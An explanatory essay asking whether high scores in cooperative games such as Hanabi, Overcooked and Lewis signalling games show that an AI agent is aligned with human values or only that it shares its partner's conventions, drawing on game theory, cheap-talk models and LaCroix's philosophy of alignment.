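# Do Cooperative Coordination Games Test Value Alignment or Only Convention-Following?

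## Conventions, values and games with a shared score

AI researchers use the term "cooperative games" for games that the players win or lose together. The card game Hanabi and the cooking video game Overcooked are standard tests of how well a program works with a partner it has never played with before. Some researchers also treat a good score as evidence that the program is aligned with people, meaning roughly that it has learned what they want and acts on it. A simpler explanation is that the program may share its partner's habits or have guessed them, much as a visitor to Britain can drive safely by keeping left without knowing where the other drivers are going.

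### Two drivers on an empty road

In a common-payoff game, all players always receive the same score. If $a$ stands for a combination of actions, one from each player, and $u_i(a)$ for player $i$'s score, then $u_1(a) = u_2(a)$ for every $a$, so neither player can gain at the other's expense. Players who want the same thing in the everyday sense may not meet this condition. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two people who each want a prize only one of them can have are in symmetrical positions but have opposed interests. Team-mates who can only win a prize together have identical interests, at least regarding the prize.

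In the textbook case, two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Each must pick a side of the road without first talking to the other.

| | Driver 2 keeps left | Driver 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Driver 1 keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two solutions, both drivers choosing left or both choosing right, are equally good, and nothing in the table favours one over the other. Each is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. If each driver tosses a coin, they pass safely half the time. In a single meeting, neither goodwill nor intelligence can improve those odds unless something outside the table, such as a sign, a custom or a memory of yesterday, points both drivers to the same side.

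Chess and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, do not have this difficulty. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that different equilibria in such games are interchangeable, so a player can learn one and rely on it against an opponent who has learned another. The equilibria are not interchangeable when drivers choose a side of the road, because a driver who keeps left will collide with an oncoming driver who keeps right.

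Hammond and colleagues tested such a clash of conventions with language models. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, one on the US practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on an Indian practice of pulling over to the left. A third model described the road scene to both. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while models without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40. The researchers created the clash deliberately, so the failure rate doesn't predict how often this would happen in real traffic. But both models were supposed to clear a path for the ambulance, so it would be odd to attribute the failures to different goals.

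### What Lewis meant by a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such solutions in his book *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One* (2026), a recent philosophical note, still describes it as arguably the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition in full. Take a population whose members keep meeting the same kind of situation, and a regularity $R$ in how they behave in it. $R$ is a convention if, every time the situation comes up:

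1. everybody follows $R$;
2. everybody expects the rest to follow it;
3. people rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. if all but one follow $R$, everybody wants the last one to follow it as well;
5. there is a rival regularity $R'$, which nobody could follow at the same time as $R$, and if all but one followed $R'$, everybody would want the last one to follow that.

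All of this must also be common knowledge, so that everybody knows it, knows that everybody knows it, and so on up.

The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary, in that a different practice could also have worked. Clauses 3 to 5 together concern what people want. Before drivers can have a convention about which side of the road to use, they must roughly agree that passing safely is better than colliding, and must know this about each other. The convention settles only which of the acceptable solutions they use. So a newcomer who picks up the convention has learned what people do, but the wants that make it worth following were already in place. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) uses the road to make a similar point about AI agents: a rule that all cars keep right prevents collisions without anyone knowing where the other cars are headed.

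Lewis asks only for *roughly* the same preferences, which leaves some room for disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a phone call that gets cut off. Both people want to go on talking, but each would rather the other paid for the second call. If one rings back and the other waits, the one who rings gets 1 and the one who waits gets 2. If both ring or both wait, both get 0. Because the two can get different payoffs, this is no longer a common-payoff game. A custom that the original caller rings back would solve the problem, but someone could follow that custom for years without noticing that the other person minds paying.

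Philosophers have since disputed almost every clause of Lewis's definition. Tyler Burge's objection matters most for machines. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that they are following a convention even though they don't know there is an alternative. A program that has learned by trial and error may well be in the same position, so requiring it to have common knowledge would be too strict. Lewis's core idea doesn't depend on that requirement. A convention is still a regularity that solves a coordination problem, that people follow because others do, and that could have been different.

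AI researchers often use the word even more loosely. Sriraman and colleagues define a convention as a collection of mutually compatible strategies, and they judge compatibility by the score alone. This definition is convenient for experimenters, but it can include behaviour that Lewis would not have called a convention. *Convention for One* mentions that people on a pavement can avoid bumping into each other by always keeping to one side or by watching and adjusting as they go. An agent that adjusts quickly will also score well with strangers, even if it shares no convention with them and doesn't know what they want.

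### Three things that alignment could mean

Formal models represent what a player wants as a reward function, $R(s, a)$, which assigns a number to each situation $s$ and combination of actions $a$. (The letter is unlucky, since Lewis used it for regularities.) A player's policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which the player chooses an action, given everything the player has seen so far. The player looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

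$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, says how much later rewards count. As an account of human values this is thin. It has room for caring about other people, because their welfare can be part of the situation being rewarded, but it has no room for reasons. Its merit is that it keeps what a player wants, $R$, apart from how the player goes about getting it, $\pi$.

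Anna and Ben want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants, Luigi's or Fabio's. If neither cares which, they face the same problem as the two drivers. But suppose Anna prefers Luigi's and Ben prefers Fabio's, so that each gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other place and 0 for eating alone. What would it take for Ben to be aligned with Anna's values?

Ben might work out from her past choices that she likes Luigi's. That is value inference, and he could do it without acting on what he learns. A swindler also needs to be good at it. Ben might also choose Luigi's because she likes it, which is serving her values. A well-meaning friend who has misread her would be trying to serve her values without having inferred them correctly. Finally, Ben might still choose Luigi's when he has to give something up for it. People who worry about whether an AI system is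 aligned usually have this last case in mind, because a system that has never had to give anything up to serve someone's values may stop serving them when it does.

Costly service is harder to observe than it looks. If Anna is already sitting in Luigi's, Ben gets 1 by joining her and 0 by going to Fabio's alone, so a Ben who thinks only of his own evening joins her as well. A more telling case is one where Ben books the table and Anna will come wherever he books. Fabio's is then worth 2 to him and 1 to her, and Luigi's the reverse. If he books Luigi's, he has given up a point and she has gained one. (He may merely be following a custom of letting the guest choose, which is why a single dinner would prove little.)

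A situation like that dinner cannot arise in a common-payoff game. Because $u_1(a) = u_2(a)$ for every $a$, whatever is best for Ben is also best for Anna. Three agents with the same beliefs about their partner will rank every action in the same order, even if one cares only about its own score, one only about the partner's, and one about both. An experimenter therefore cannot tell them apart from their moves alone, however many games are recorded.

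### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Most programs that play games well learn by self-play, in which one learning agent controls all the players and improves by playing with or against copies of itself. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Its drawback in a cooperative game is that the copies can settle on any of several equally good solutions, and a separate training run may settle on a different one. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare this to choosing which side of the road to drive on. The drawback doesn't affect the self-play score, because copies from the same run always use the same side.

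In cross-play, the experimenter trains several agents separately and then pairs them with each other. If the score collapses, this reveals that the agents had conventions their new partners did not share. However, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) observe in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that the drop does not identify those conventions.

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner from the first game. In Hu and colleagues' stricter definition, several designers agree on a training method and apply it independently, without comparing the resulting agents, which must then play well together at once. Ad hoc teamwork drops the assumption of a common method. The partner may come from anywhere, and the agent typically has to learn about its team-mates as it plays, like a robot footballer joining another team. Playing with people counts as ad hoc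 teamwork because nobody trained them by the designers' method.

Tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, so researchers often use a human proxy, a program trained on records of human play that stands in for a person. The usual technique is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the move a recorded person made in a given situation. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, did this for Overcooked. They split their records in two and cloned a model from each half, one for agents to train with and the other to test them. The proxies that Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, made for Hanabi start as clones and then improve through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clone's choices. Both sets of proxies are based on records of what people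 did, with no separate record of what those people wanted, and the experimenter scores the proxies' games by the official rules.

### The rules of Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players work together to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, and four cards in a game with four or five.

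On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it. This uses one of the group's eight information tokens. A player who discards a card draws another and recovers a token. A played card stays on its stack if it is the next one in the sequence. Otherwise, the group loses the card and one of its three lives. Completing a stack also recovers a token. Play stops when all the stacks are complete, when the lives have run out, or one round after somebody draws the last card. Each card on a stack is worth a point, up to 25. A group that loses all its lives scores 0 under the published rules, though some researchers let it keep the points it had.

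Bard and colleagues calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few for everyone to learn both the colour and the number of every card they need to play. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. A player who hears "this card is red" may reason that nobody would use a token on that hint unless the card were playable now, and so play it without knowing its number. Even beginners do this in their first game. Bard and colleagues consider this reasoning about other players' beliefs and intentions central to the game, and they are probably right about how people learn it. But the player already assumes that the partner wants a high score, and uses that assumption to work out what the hint must mean.

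Some conventions about what a hint means are also more arbitrary than others. Almost any two sensible players would come to use hints to point out playable cards. But Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to use "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand.

Overcooked puts two cooks in a small kitchen. In the simplified version that Carroll and colleagues built for research, a player puts three onions in a pot, lets them cook for 20 time steps, pours the soup into a dish and carries it to the serving counter. Each player can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Each soup served earns both players 20 points, and in the original experiments the score was the total after 400 steps.

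Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so the hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts. One is so cramped that the cooks keep colliding. Another is a ring, where they have to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other. Choosing whether to go clockwise or anticlockwise is the same kind of problem as choosing which side of the road to drive on. In a third, neither cook can reach everything, so one has to pass ingredients to the other.

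### What a shared score leaves uncertain

Write $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the score that an agent with policy $\pi_1$ can expect with a partner whose policy is $\pi_2$. An agent preparing for strangers looks for

$$\pi_1^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_1} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}\left[J(\pi_1, \pi_2)\right],$$

the policy that does best on average over the partners it might meet. The reward function is inside $J$, and in Hanabi or Overcooked both players know it from the rules. The only unknown is $\pi_2$. Sriraman and colleagues describe their own problem in just these terms: all agents receive the same reward, and what the newcomer has to find out is which solution the partner is prepared to follow.

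In theory, a high score in such a game is evidence that an agent can predict or match its partner's policy. Because the players share a known reward, the agent never has to infer what its partner values or give up any of its own reward to help. In an assistance game, by contrast, only the human knows the reward function, and in some signalling games the sender's wishes are private.

The argument assumes that the partner cares only about the official score, which is doubtful when the partner is a person. Hammond and colleagues remark that two humans rarely have exactly the same objectives. Two players on a sports team both want to win, but each may also want to score the winning point.

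Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in Overcooked where this could matter. A human cook stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs onions. Given the layout, the best plan is for the human to add an onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the human seems about to fetch a plate. Judged by the score, that is a mistake, which a good agent will foresee and work around. But the person may simply prefer serving soup to carrying onions, and the agent that works around the "mistake" earns the same points in either case. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether real players have such preferences and whether agents that score well respect them.

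## What signalling games reveal about a sender's wishes

In Hanabi and Overcooked, everyone knows what counts as winning. In a signalling game, one player (the sender) knows something that the other (the receiver) needs in order to act well. This may be a fact about the world or what the sender wants. Signalling games are therefore a simple setting for studying how much a receiver can learn about a sender's wishes from the sender's signals.

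### Two codes that work equally well

David Lewis introduced the game in *Convention*, using a story from the American Revolution. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) retell it in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission*. The sexton of Old North Church knows whether the British soldiers are staying at home, setting out by land or setting out by sea, and he hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns and must decide what warning to give. Both men want the warning to be right.

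The simplest signalling game, which Skyrms (2008) analyses in *Signals*, has two states, two signals and two acts. A fair coin toss determines the state. The sender sees the state and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. Sending a signal carries no penalty, and neither signal has a meaning in advance.

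A sender who uses different signals for different states can either give signal 1 in state 1 and signal 2 in state 2 ($S_1$), or do the reverse ($S_2$). A receiver who responds to the signals can either answer signal 1 with act 1 and signal 2 with act 2 ($R_1$), or do the reverse ($R_2$). The table shows how often each combination succeeds.

| | Receiver uses $R_1$ | Receiver uses $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
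| Sender uses $S_1$ | always | never |
| Sender uses $S_2$ | never | always |

This has the same form as the table for the two drivers. Lewis called the two combinations that always succeed "signalling systems". Swapping the two signals in both players' strategies turns one system into the other without changing anyone's payoff. According to Skyrms, this symmetry makes the meaning of the signals purely conventional.

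Now suppose that many pairs learn to signal in isolation. Nothing favours either system, so about half the pairs should settle on each. In cross-play, about half the new pairs will share a system and succeed every time, and the rest will fail every time. The average success rate will be about one half, which is what the receivers would get by ignoring the signals and guessing, even though every player wants the same thing as their partner.

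The failing pairs' signals carry enough information. Skyrms points out that a signal can carry as much information as possible about the state, and about what the receiver will do, while the receiver does the wrong thing every time. Anyone who knew the sender's code could infer the state perfectly from the signal.

### How codes arise by trial and error

Skyrms wanted to know whether players who start without a code, and without much intelligence, could end up with one. He first models evolution, using an equation called the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average in its population. Let $x$ be the share of senders who use $S_1$ and $y$ the share of receivers who use $R_1$, with everyone else using $S_2$ or $R_2$. For this game the equations come to

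$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

If more than half the receivers use $R_1$, then $S_1$ earns more than $S_2$ and spreads among the senders. Likewise, if more than half the senders use $S_1$, then $R_1$ spreads among the receivers. An even split is an equilibrium, but the slightest disturbance can upset it. From almost every starting point, everyone ends up using either $S_1$ and $R_1$ or $S_2$ and $R_2$, depending on which pair was more common at the start.

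Skyrms also describes two individuals who learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, containing balls for the two signals, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, containing balls for the two acts. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and makes the choice it represents. After a success, both put the ball back with another of the same colour, which makes the same choice more likely next time. Mathematicians have proved that with two equally likely states this process reaches a signalling system with probability one. Neither player has to think about the other, and the receiver ends up doing what the sender wants every time without representing the sender's wishes.

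Learning is less reliable in slightly harder games. In Jeffrey Barrett's simulations, urn learning failed in 9.6% of runs with three states and three signals, 21.9% with four of each and 59.4% with eight. Skyrms concludes in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that when some states are more likely than others, evolution can also get stuck in a "pooling" equilibrium, where signals convey nothing. If one state comes up 80% of the time, receivers who always bet on it are right 80% of the time, and a few newcomers who respond to the meaningless signals will do worse. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) reports a similar pattern in small groups of people, who quickly developed conventions in the basic game but were less likely to do so with more than two states or with unequal odds.

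AI researchers have since built many models of communication on the same plan, with neural networks in place of urns. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023) review them in *Models of symbol emergence in communication* and object that most treat meaning as a mapping from signals to objects, which leaves out most of what people do with language. They also found that Lewis's book uses "coordination" 138 times and "information" 11 times, while the 2010 edition of Skyrms's book uses "coordination" 7 times and "information" 358 times.

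### Hearing "left" without knowing the code

Suppose that the hidden state is a wish. A partner wants you to go left or right, with even odds, and says "left". The partner may be using a straight code, in which "left" means left, or an inverted one, in which it means right. If $q$ is the probability of the straight code, and the choice of code doesn't depend on the wish, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wants left} \mid \text{says "left"}) = \frac{0.5\,q}{0.5\,q + 0.5\,(1-q)} = q.$$

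So if the straight code has probability 0.9, a listener who hears "left" can be 90% sure that the partner wants left. If it has probability 0.5, the chance stays at 50% and the listener learns nothing about what the partner wants, even though the message would reveal it to anyone who knew the code.

With even odds, a partner says "left" half the time under either code, so even a thousand remarks won't reveal which code they are using. Asking for confirmation doesn't help either if "yes" might be inverted too. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) mentions that the Greek for "yes" is "ne", and that an American visitor to Greece may feel like a subject in this experiment.

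To break the tie, the listener needs evidence about the partner's wish that doesn't depend on the code. The listener could go left and see whether the partner gets what they wanted. If the code is fixed, one clear result identifies it, whether that result is a success or a failure. In Lewis's game the receiver's own score is enough, because the sender gets the same score. Weaker evidence takes longer. If the listener has to judge by the partner's expression, and reads it correctly 80% of the time, then one pleased look after going left raises the probability of the straight code from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. Knowing how often the partner wants each direction would also help. If the partner wants left 70% of the time and says "left" about 70% of the time, they are probably using the straight code.

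People rarely start at 0.5. Lewis thought they settle on a convention through agreement, precedent or salience (one option standing out), and a shared language supplies plenty of precedent. Farrell and Rabin accept that an inverted English is technically an equilibrium. In it, an able applicant says "my ability is low" and the employer understands. They also accept a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the employer ignores whatever the applicant says. But they think it absurd to expect either among people who share a language, and they are surely right. Two programs that developed their signals from scratch have no such precedent, so 0.5 is a reasonable starting point for them.

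The example also suggests that convention-following and value inference are connected, because when wishes are private and speech is the only evidence, a listener has to know the convention to work out the wish. But a listener can know the convention without trying to work out the wish. If a passenger says "left" while pointing at her own front door on the right, a driver who has only learned to turn left at the word "left" will turn left, while a driver who is trying to work out where she wants to go will probably turn right. The two drivers behave identically on every trip where the passenger doesn't misspeak.

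### When the sender has a reason to exaggerate

So far the sender has had no reason to mislead anyone. Farrell and Rabin give an example in which she might. An employer, Rayco, must put Sally in a demanding job or an easy one without knowing her ability. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and stressed in one above it, she can tell Rayco the truth and Rayco can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

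Most real cases fall somewhere in between. The standard model of them comes from the 1982 article that lent the later survey its title: Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, let the state be any number on a scale and gave the sender a bias. In the version that textbooks usually work through, the state $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees $t$ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a number $a$. Their payoffs are

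$$U_R = -(t-a)^2, \qquad U_S = -(t+b-a)^2.$$

The receiver wants $a$ to match the state, while the sender wants $a$ to exceed the state by $b$. Both know $b$, which is 0.1 in what follows.

Complete honesty can't last when the sender wants the receiver to act on a different value from the true one. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0.5 but wanted him to act on 0.6 would report 0.6. The receiver would learn to discount her reports, and she would exaggerate more to compensate. But a vague message can survive, because the only lie available may move the receiver further than she wants.

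Suppose that the sender says "low" when $t$ is below some cutoff $c$ and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low", the receiver knows only that $t$ lies between 0 and $c$, and does best by choosing the midpoint, $c/2$. On hearing "high", the best choice is $(1+c)/2$. For the sender to keep to this code, she must be indifferent between the two messages when $t$ is exactly $c$. Her ideal number, $c + 0.1$, must then lie halfway between the receiver's two choices:

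$$c + 0.1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{c}{2}, \qquad \text{so } c = 0.3.$$

The receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender who sees 0.25 wants the receiver to choose 0.35, and 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65, so she sincerely says "low".

The same reasoning applies at every cutoff, and Wolitzky (2024) reduces it, in *Lecture 4* of his MIT lecture notes, to the rule that each cutoff equals twice the one before it, minus the one before that, plus $4b$. Each interval must therefore be $4b$ longer than the one below it. With $b = 0.1$, a second interval would be 0.4 longer than the first and a third 0.8 longer than the first, so the three would cover more than 1.2 on a scale of length 1. This sender and receiver can therefore sustain at most two messages and cannot make their talk more precise by adding a third.

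In general, $N$ messages are possible only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven messages. A third message becomes possible only when the bias falls below 1/12, and at 0.25 or more the sender can't credibly say anything. A larger vocabulary doesn't change these limits. (In a *Corrigendum*, Kono and Kandori (2021) fixed errors in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but the theorem itself was correct.) Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, so the limits describe fairly ruthless players.

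After hearing "low", the receiver can work out that the sender's ideal number lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and is 0.25 on average. The receiver then chooses 0.15 rather than 0.25, which shows that a player can infer another player's values without serving them.

Refusing to give way also leads to larger losses. With the two-message code, the receiver loses about 0.031 per round on average, compared with 0.083 if nobody talks. If the receiver could promise always to add 0.1 to whatever the sender reported, the sender would have no reason to lie. The receiver would then lose only 0.01 per round and the sender nothing, so both would be better off. But the promise would have to be binding, because a receiver who knows the true state is tempted to match it exactly, and a sender who expects this will go back to exaggerating. As Wolitzky notes, a receiver in a cheap-talk game cannot commit to a rule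 in advance.

### When a convention takes sides

Sometimes nobody has private information, and the players disagree only about which convention to follow. Economists call this problem the battle of the sexes, and Anna and Ben faced it with their two restaurants. In the version Farrell and Rabin retell, a couple must choose between a prize fight, which Pat prefers, and the opera, which Chris prefers. (Their printed table swaps the two players' tastes.) Pat's payoff comes first in each cell.

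| | Chris goes to the opera | Chris goes to the fight |
|---|---|---|
| Pat goes to the opera | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Pat goes to the fight | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Always going to the opera or always going to the fight would work as a convention. Either way, the couple always meet and their payoffs add up to 3. But under the opera convention, Chris gets the better evening every time.

Pat may have good reason to go along with the opera convention. Without a convention, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks their own favourite two-thirds of the time. They then meet on only four evenings in nine, and each gets 2/3 on average, less than the 1 Pat gets from always going to the opera with Chris. So an observer who sees Pat at the opera every week can't conclude that Pat likes it. A program that learned to book the tickets from years of records would have a perfect coordination score, but it would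 also favour Chris's preference without anyone having decided that it should.

Talking may not settle the matter. Farrell and Rabin expect each player to argue for their own favourite outcome, and if the two announcements conflict, neither counts for much unless both players know who is in charge. A rigid social convention can then work better than conversation. They cite Rabin's result that, with enough rounds of talk, each player in any plausible equilibrium expects at least as much as they would get from the other's favourite outcome, so the worst that can happen to Pat is having to say "you choose". Taking turns would give each player 1.5 on average, but someone would have to notice that they want different things before suggesting it.

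### Does alignment require language?

In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2022) uses signalling theory to make a stronger claim about AI, that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. By "robust" he means that two parties' values are close enough for the situation, and higher stakes require closer values. By linguistic communication he means the abilities behind natural language rather than any particular language.

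His argument starts from what economists call a principal-agent problem, which can arise whenever one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), as a homeowner does with an estate agent. It has seven steps:

1. *Principal-agent problems are mainly problems of unequal information.* If the principal knows everything the agent knows and does, a suitable contract can make even an agent with different goals behave as the principal would. And an agent with exactly the same goals can still fail. LaCroix imagines a principal who picks a number and an agent who has to guess it for both to be paid.
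2. *Value alignment has the same structure.* A person delegates a task, and the agent happens to be an AI system.
3. *So value alignment is mainly a problem of unequal information.*
4. *Solving such a problem requires some way of transferring information, and harder problems require richer ways.* Part of the support comes from human evolution: some researchers think that our ancestors needed better communication once cooperation depended on tracking the reputations of people who weren't present.
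5. *So robust alignment in complex cases requires a rich way of transferring information.*
6. *Language is uniquely good at this.* Its words combine into an unlimited number of new sentences, whose meanings depend on the parts and how they fit together. Simple signalling systems lack this.
7. *So robust alignment in complex cases requires language.*

The number-guessing example is convincing, and separately trained pairs in Lewis's game support the same point. But the first step seems too strong. A contract can only control an agent that responds to its rewards and penalties, and LaCroix acknowledges that a contract needs adequate incentives. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the players need to talk because one knows more than the other, but the difference in their goals determines how much talking can achieve. With a bias of 0.1, even players who can use all of English end up with only two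 useful messages.

The sixth step is also weaker than the conclusion requires. Language may be the richest means of communication we know of, but it may not be the only one that could be rich enough. An obvious rival is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers from someone's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing. LaCroix replies that many rewards can explain the same behaviour, that the method wrongly assumes people act optimally, and that language would be much faster. These are real difficulties, and speed matters when there is no time to watch someone make mistakes. But they show that language helps a great deal, not that nothing else could work. LaCroix comes close to conceding this when he describes language as "at least a highly effective" means of transferring information.

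LaCroix considers the objection that a machine might read people's values directly from their brains, without using language. He answers that thought itself may take place in a mental language, so the machine would still be using language. This reply depends on a disputed theory of mind, and it stretches "language" to cover something two people couldn't use to talk to each other. He can more easily answer the objection that people talk constantly and still disagree about values, because he claims only that language is necessary for value alignment, not sufficient.

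LaCroix's treatment of language models is less convincing today. In 2022 he argued that they are no counterexample because they only handle the form of language. People now routinely tell these systems what they want in ordinary sentences, and get it. Whether or not the systems understand in a philosopher's sense, they can receive detailed information about people's wishes. If that counts as linguistic communication, they meet his condition. But the condition was never sufficient, so whether they serve the people who instruct them remains an open question.

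LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, still treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, but now holds that a badly specified objective can cause an alignment problem by itself. An estate agent has goals of her own, which a good contract can take into account, but on his view an AI system has only the objective its designers gave it, and they can't specify what they want completely and correctly. His main example is predictive policing. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which largely reflect where the police have been. It sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, the officers make more arrests there, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction.

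LaCroix now describes misalignment along three axes. The first is whether the system's objective matches the true goal, and the second is whether people can observe and check what the system does. The third is whether the goals that count are only those of the people who build, sell and use the system or those of everyone it affects. Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on the others, and a system may serve its owner well while disadvantaging a neighbour, as the ticket-booking program does with Chris and Pat. LaCroix therefore wants to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, which he considers a matter for institutions as well as engineers. He also expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect more people, but presents this as a hypothesis.

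Lewis's game involves only one of these difficulties, unequal information. The rules give both players the same objective, and there is no third party whose goals could matter. The same is true of Hanabi, where players signal with hints instead of lanterns.

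## Hanabi between machines and zero-shot coordination

Unlike a lantern in a belfry, a hint in Hanabi has a literal meaning fixed by the rules. A player who points at two cards and says "red" must be pointing at red cards. But hints are scarce, so good teams also give them a second meaning, which the rules don't specify. Programs that learn by self-play are very good at developing these second meanings, and for some years this made them very poor partners for players they hadn't trained with.

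### Scores near 25 that collapsed with a new partner

Bard and colleagues documented the problem in 2019. The best two-player learning program they reported, the Bayesian Action Decoder, averaged 23.92 points out of 25 with a copy of itself and reached a perfect score in 58.6% of games. Another program, which practised for 20 billion turns, averaged 22.73. They then paired ten separately trained versions of this second program with one another. Each version scored 20 or more with itself, but scores dropped sharply when it played with the others, in some cases to almost zero.

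One version used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was safe to discard, while another used the hint's colour to indicate which card to play. If the first version hints to the second, the second may play a card it was meant to discard, costing the team a life. After three such mistakes the game ends with no points, which helps explain why the scores fell so far.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020 with a stronger program, the Simplified Action Decoder. They trained twelve versions, which averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

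These codes arise much as they do in Skyrms's urns. Suppose that early in training an agent happens to hint yellow slightly more often when its partner's fifth card is playable. Playing the fifth card after "yellow" then succeeds slightly more often than chance. This makes the hint more useful, which strengthens the habit. In another run, a different habit develops by chance.

Self-play doesn't always produce incompatible agents. Rainbow, a third program that Bard and colleagues tested, learned nearly the same strategy in every run, which was to hint a number to show that the newest card is playable. They suspect that this was partly because Rainbow could remember only the last action, which left it few conventions to choose from. It was also a weaker player, averaging 20.64 points.

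### The lever game and Other-Play

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. Nine levers are worth 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth is worth 0.9. If the players choose different levers, they get nothing.

Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, because that is the highest reward a pair of copies can get. But agents from different training runs have usually settled on different levers, so they choose the same one only about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever gives slightly less, but it is the only one a stranger can pick out, because the other nine are alike.

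Suppose that both players choose the 0.9 lever with probability $p$ and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. Their expected score is

$$0.9\,p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}.$$

This comes to 0.11 when $p = 0$ and 0.9 when $p = 1$, and no value in between does better than 0.9.

Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, leads agents to this answer. The agent still practises with a copy of itself, but the program shuffles the copy's labels for the nine equal levers before every game. If the agent always pulls lever 3, the copy pulls whichever lever now carries that label, and they match one time in nine. If it always pulls the 0.9 lever, they match every time, because the shuffle leaves that lever alone. In general, Other-Play looks for

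$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, meaning the relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. Each relabelling $\phi$ is equally likely. The agent therefore maximises its average score over all the ways in which an otherwise identical partner might have broken the ties.

In Hanabi the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. In each training game the two players see the colours under different random relabellings, so a card that is red to one may be blue to the other. This prevents them from learning a private meaning for "red". Numbers keep their labels, because a 1 must always be played before a 2.

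| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

"Card prediction" is an additional training task in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable or safe to discard. Although the task is unrelated to symmetry, it alone raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to rely on literal information.

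Shuffling the colours also leaves some private codes intact. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling doesn't affect this code because it treats all colours alike.

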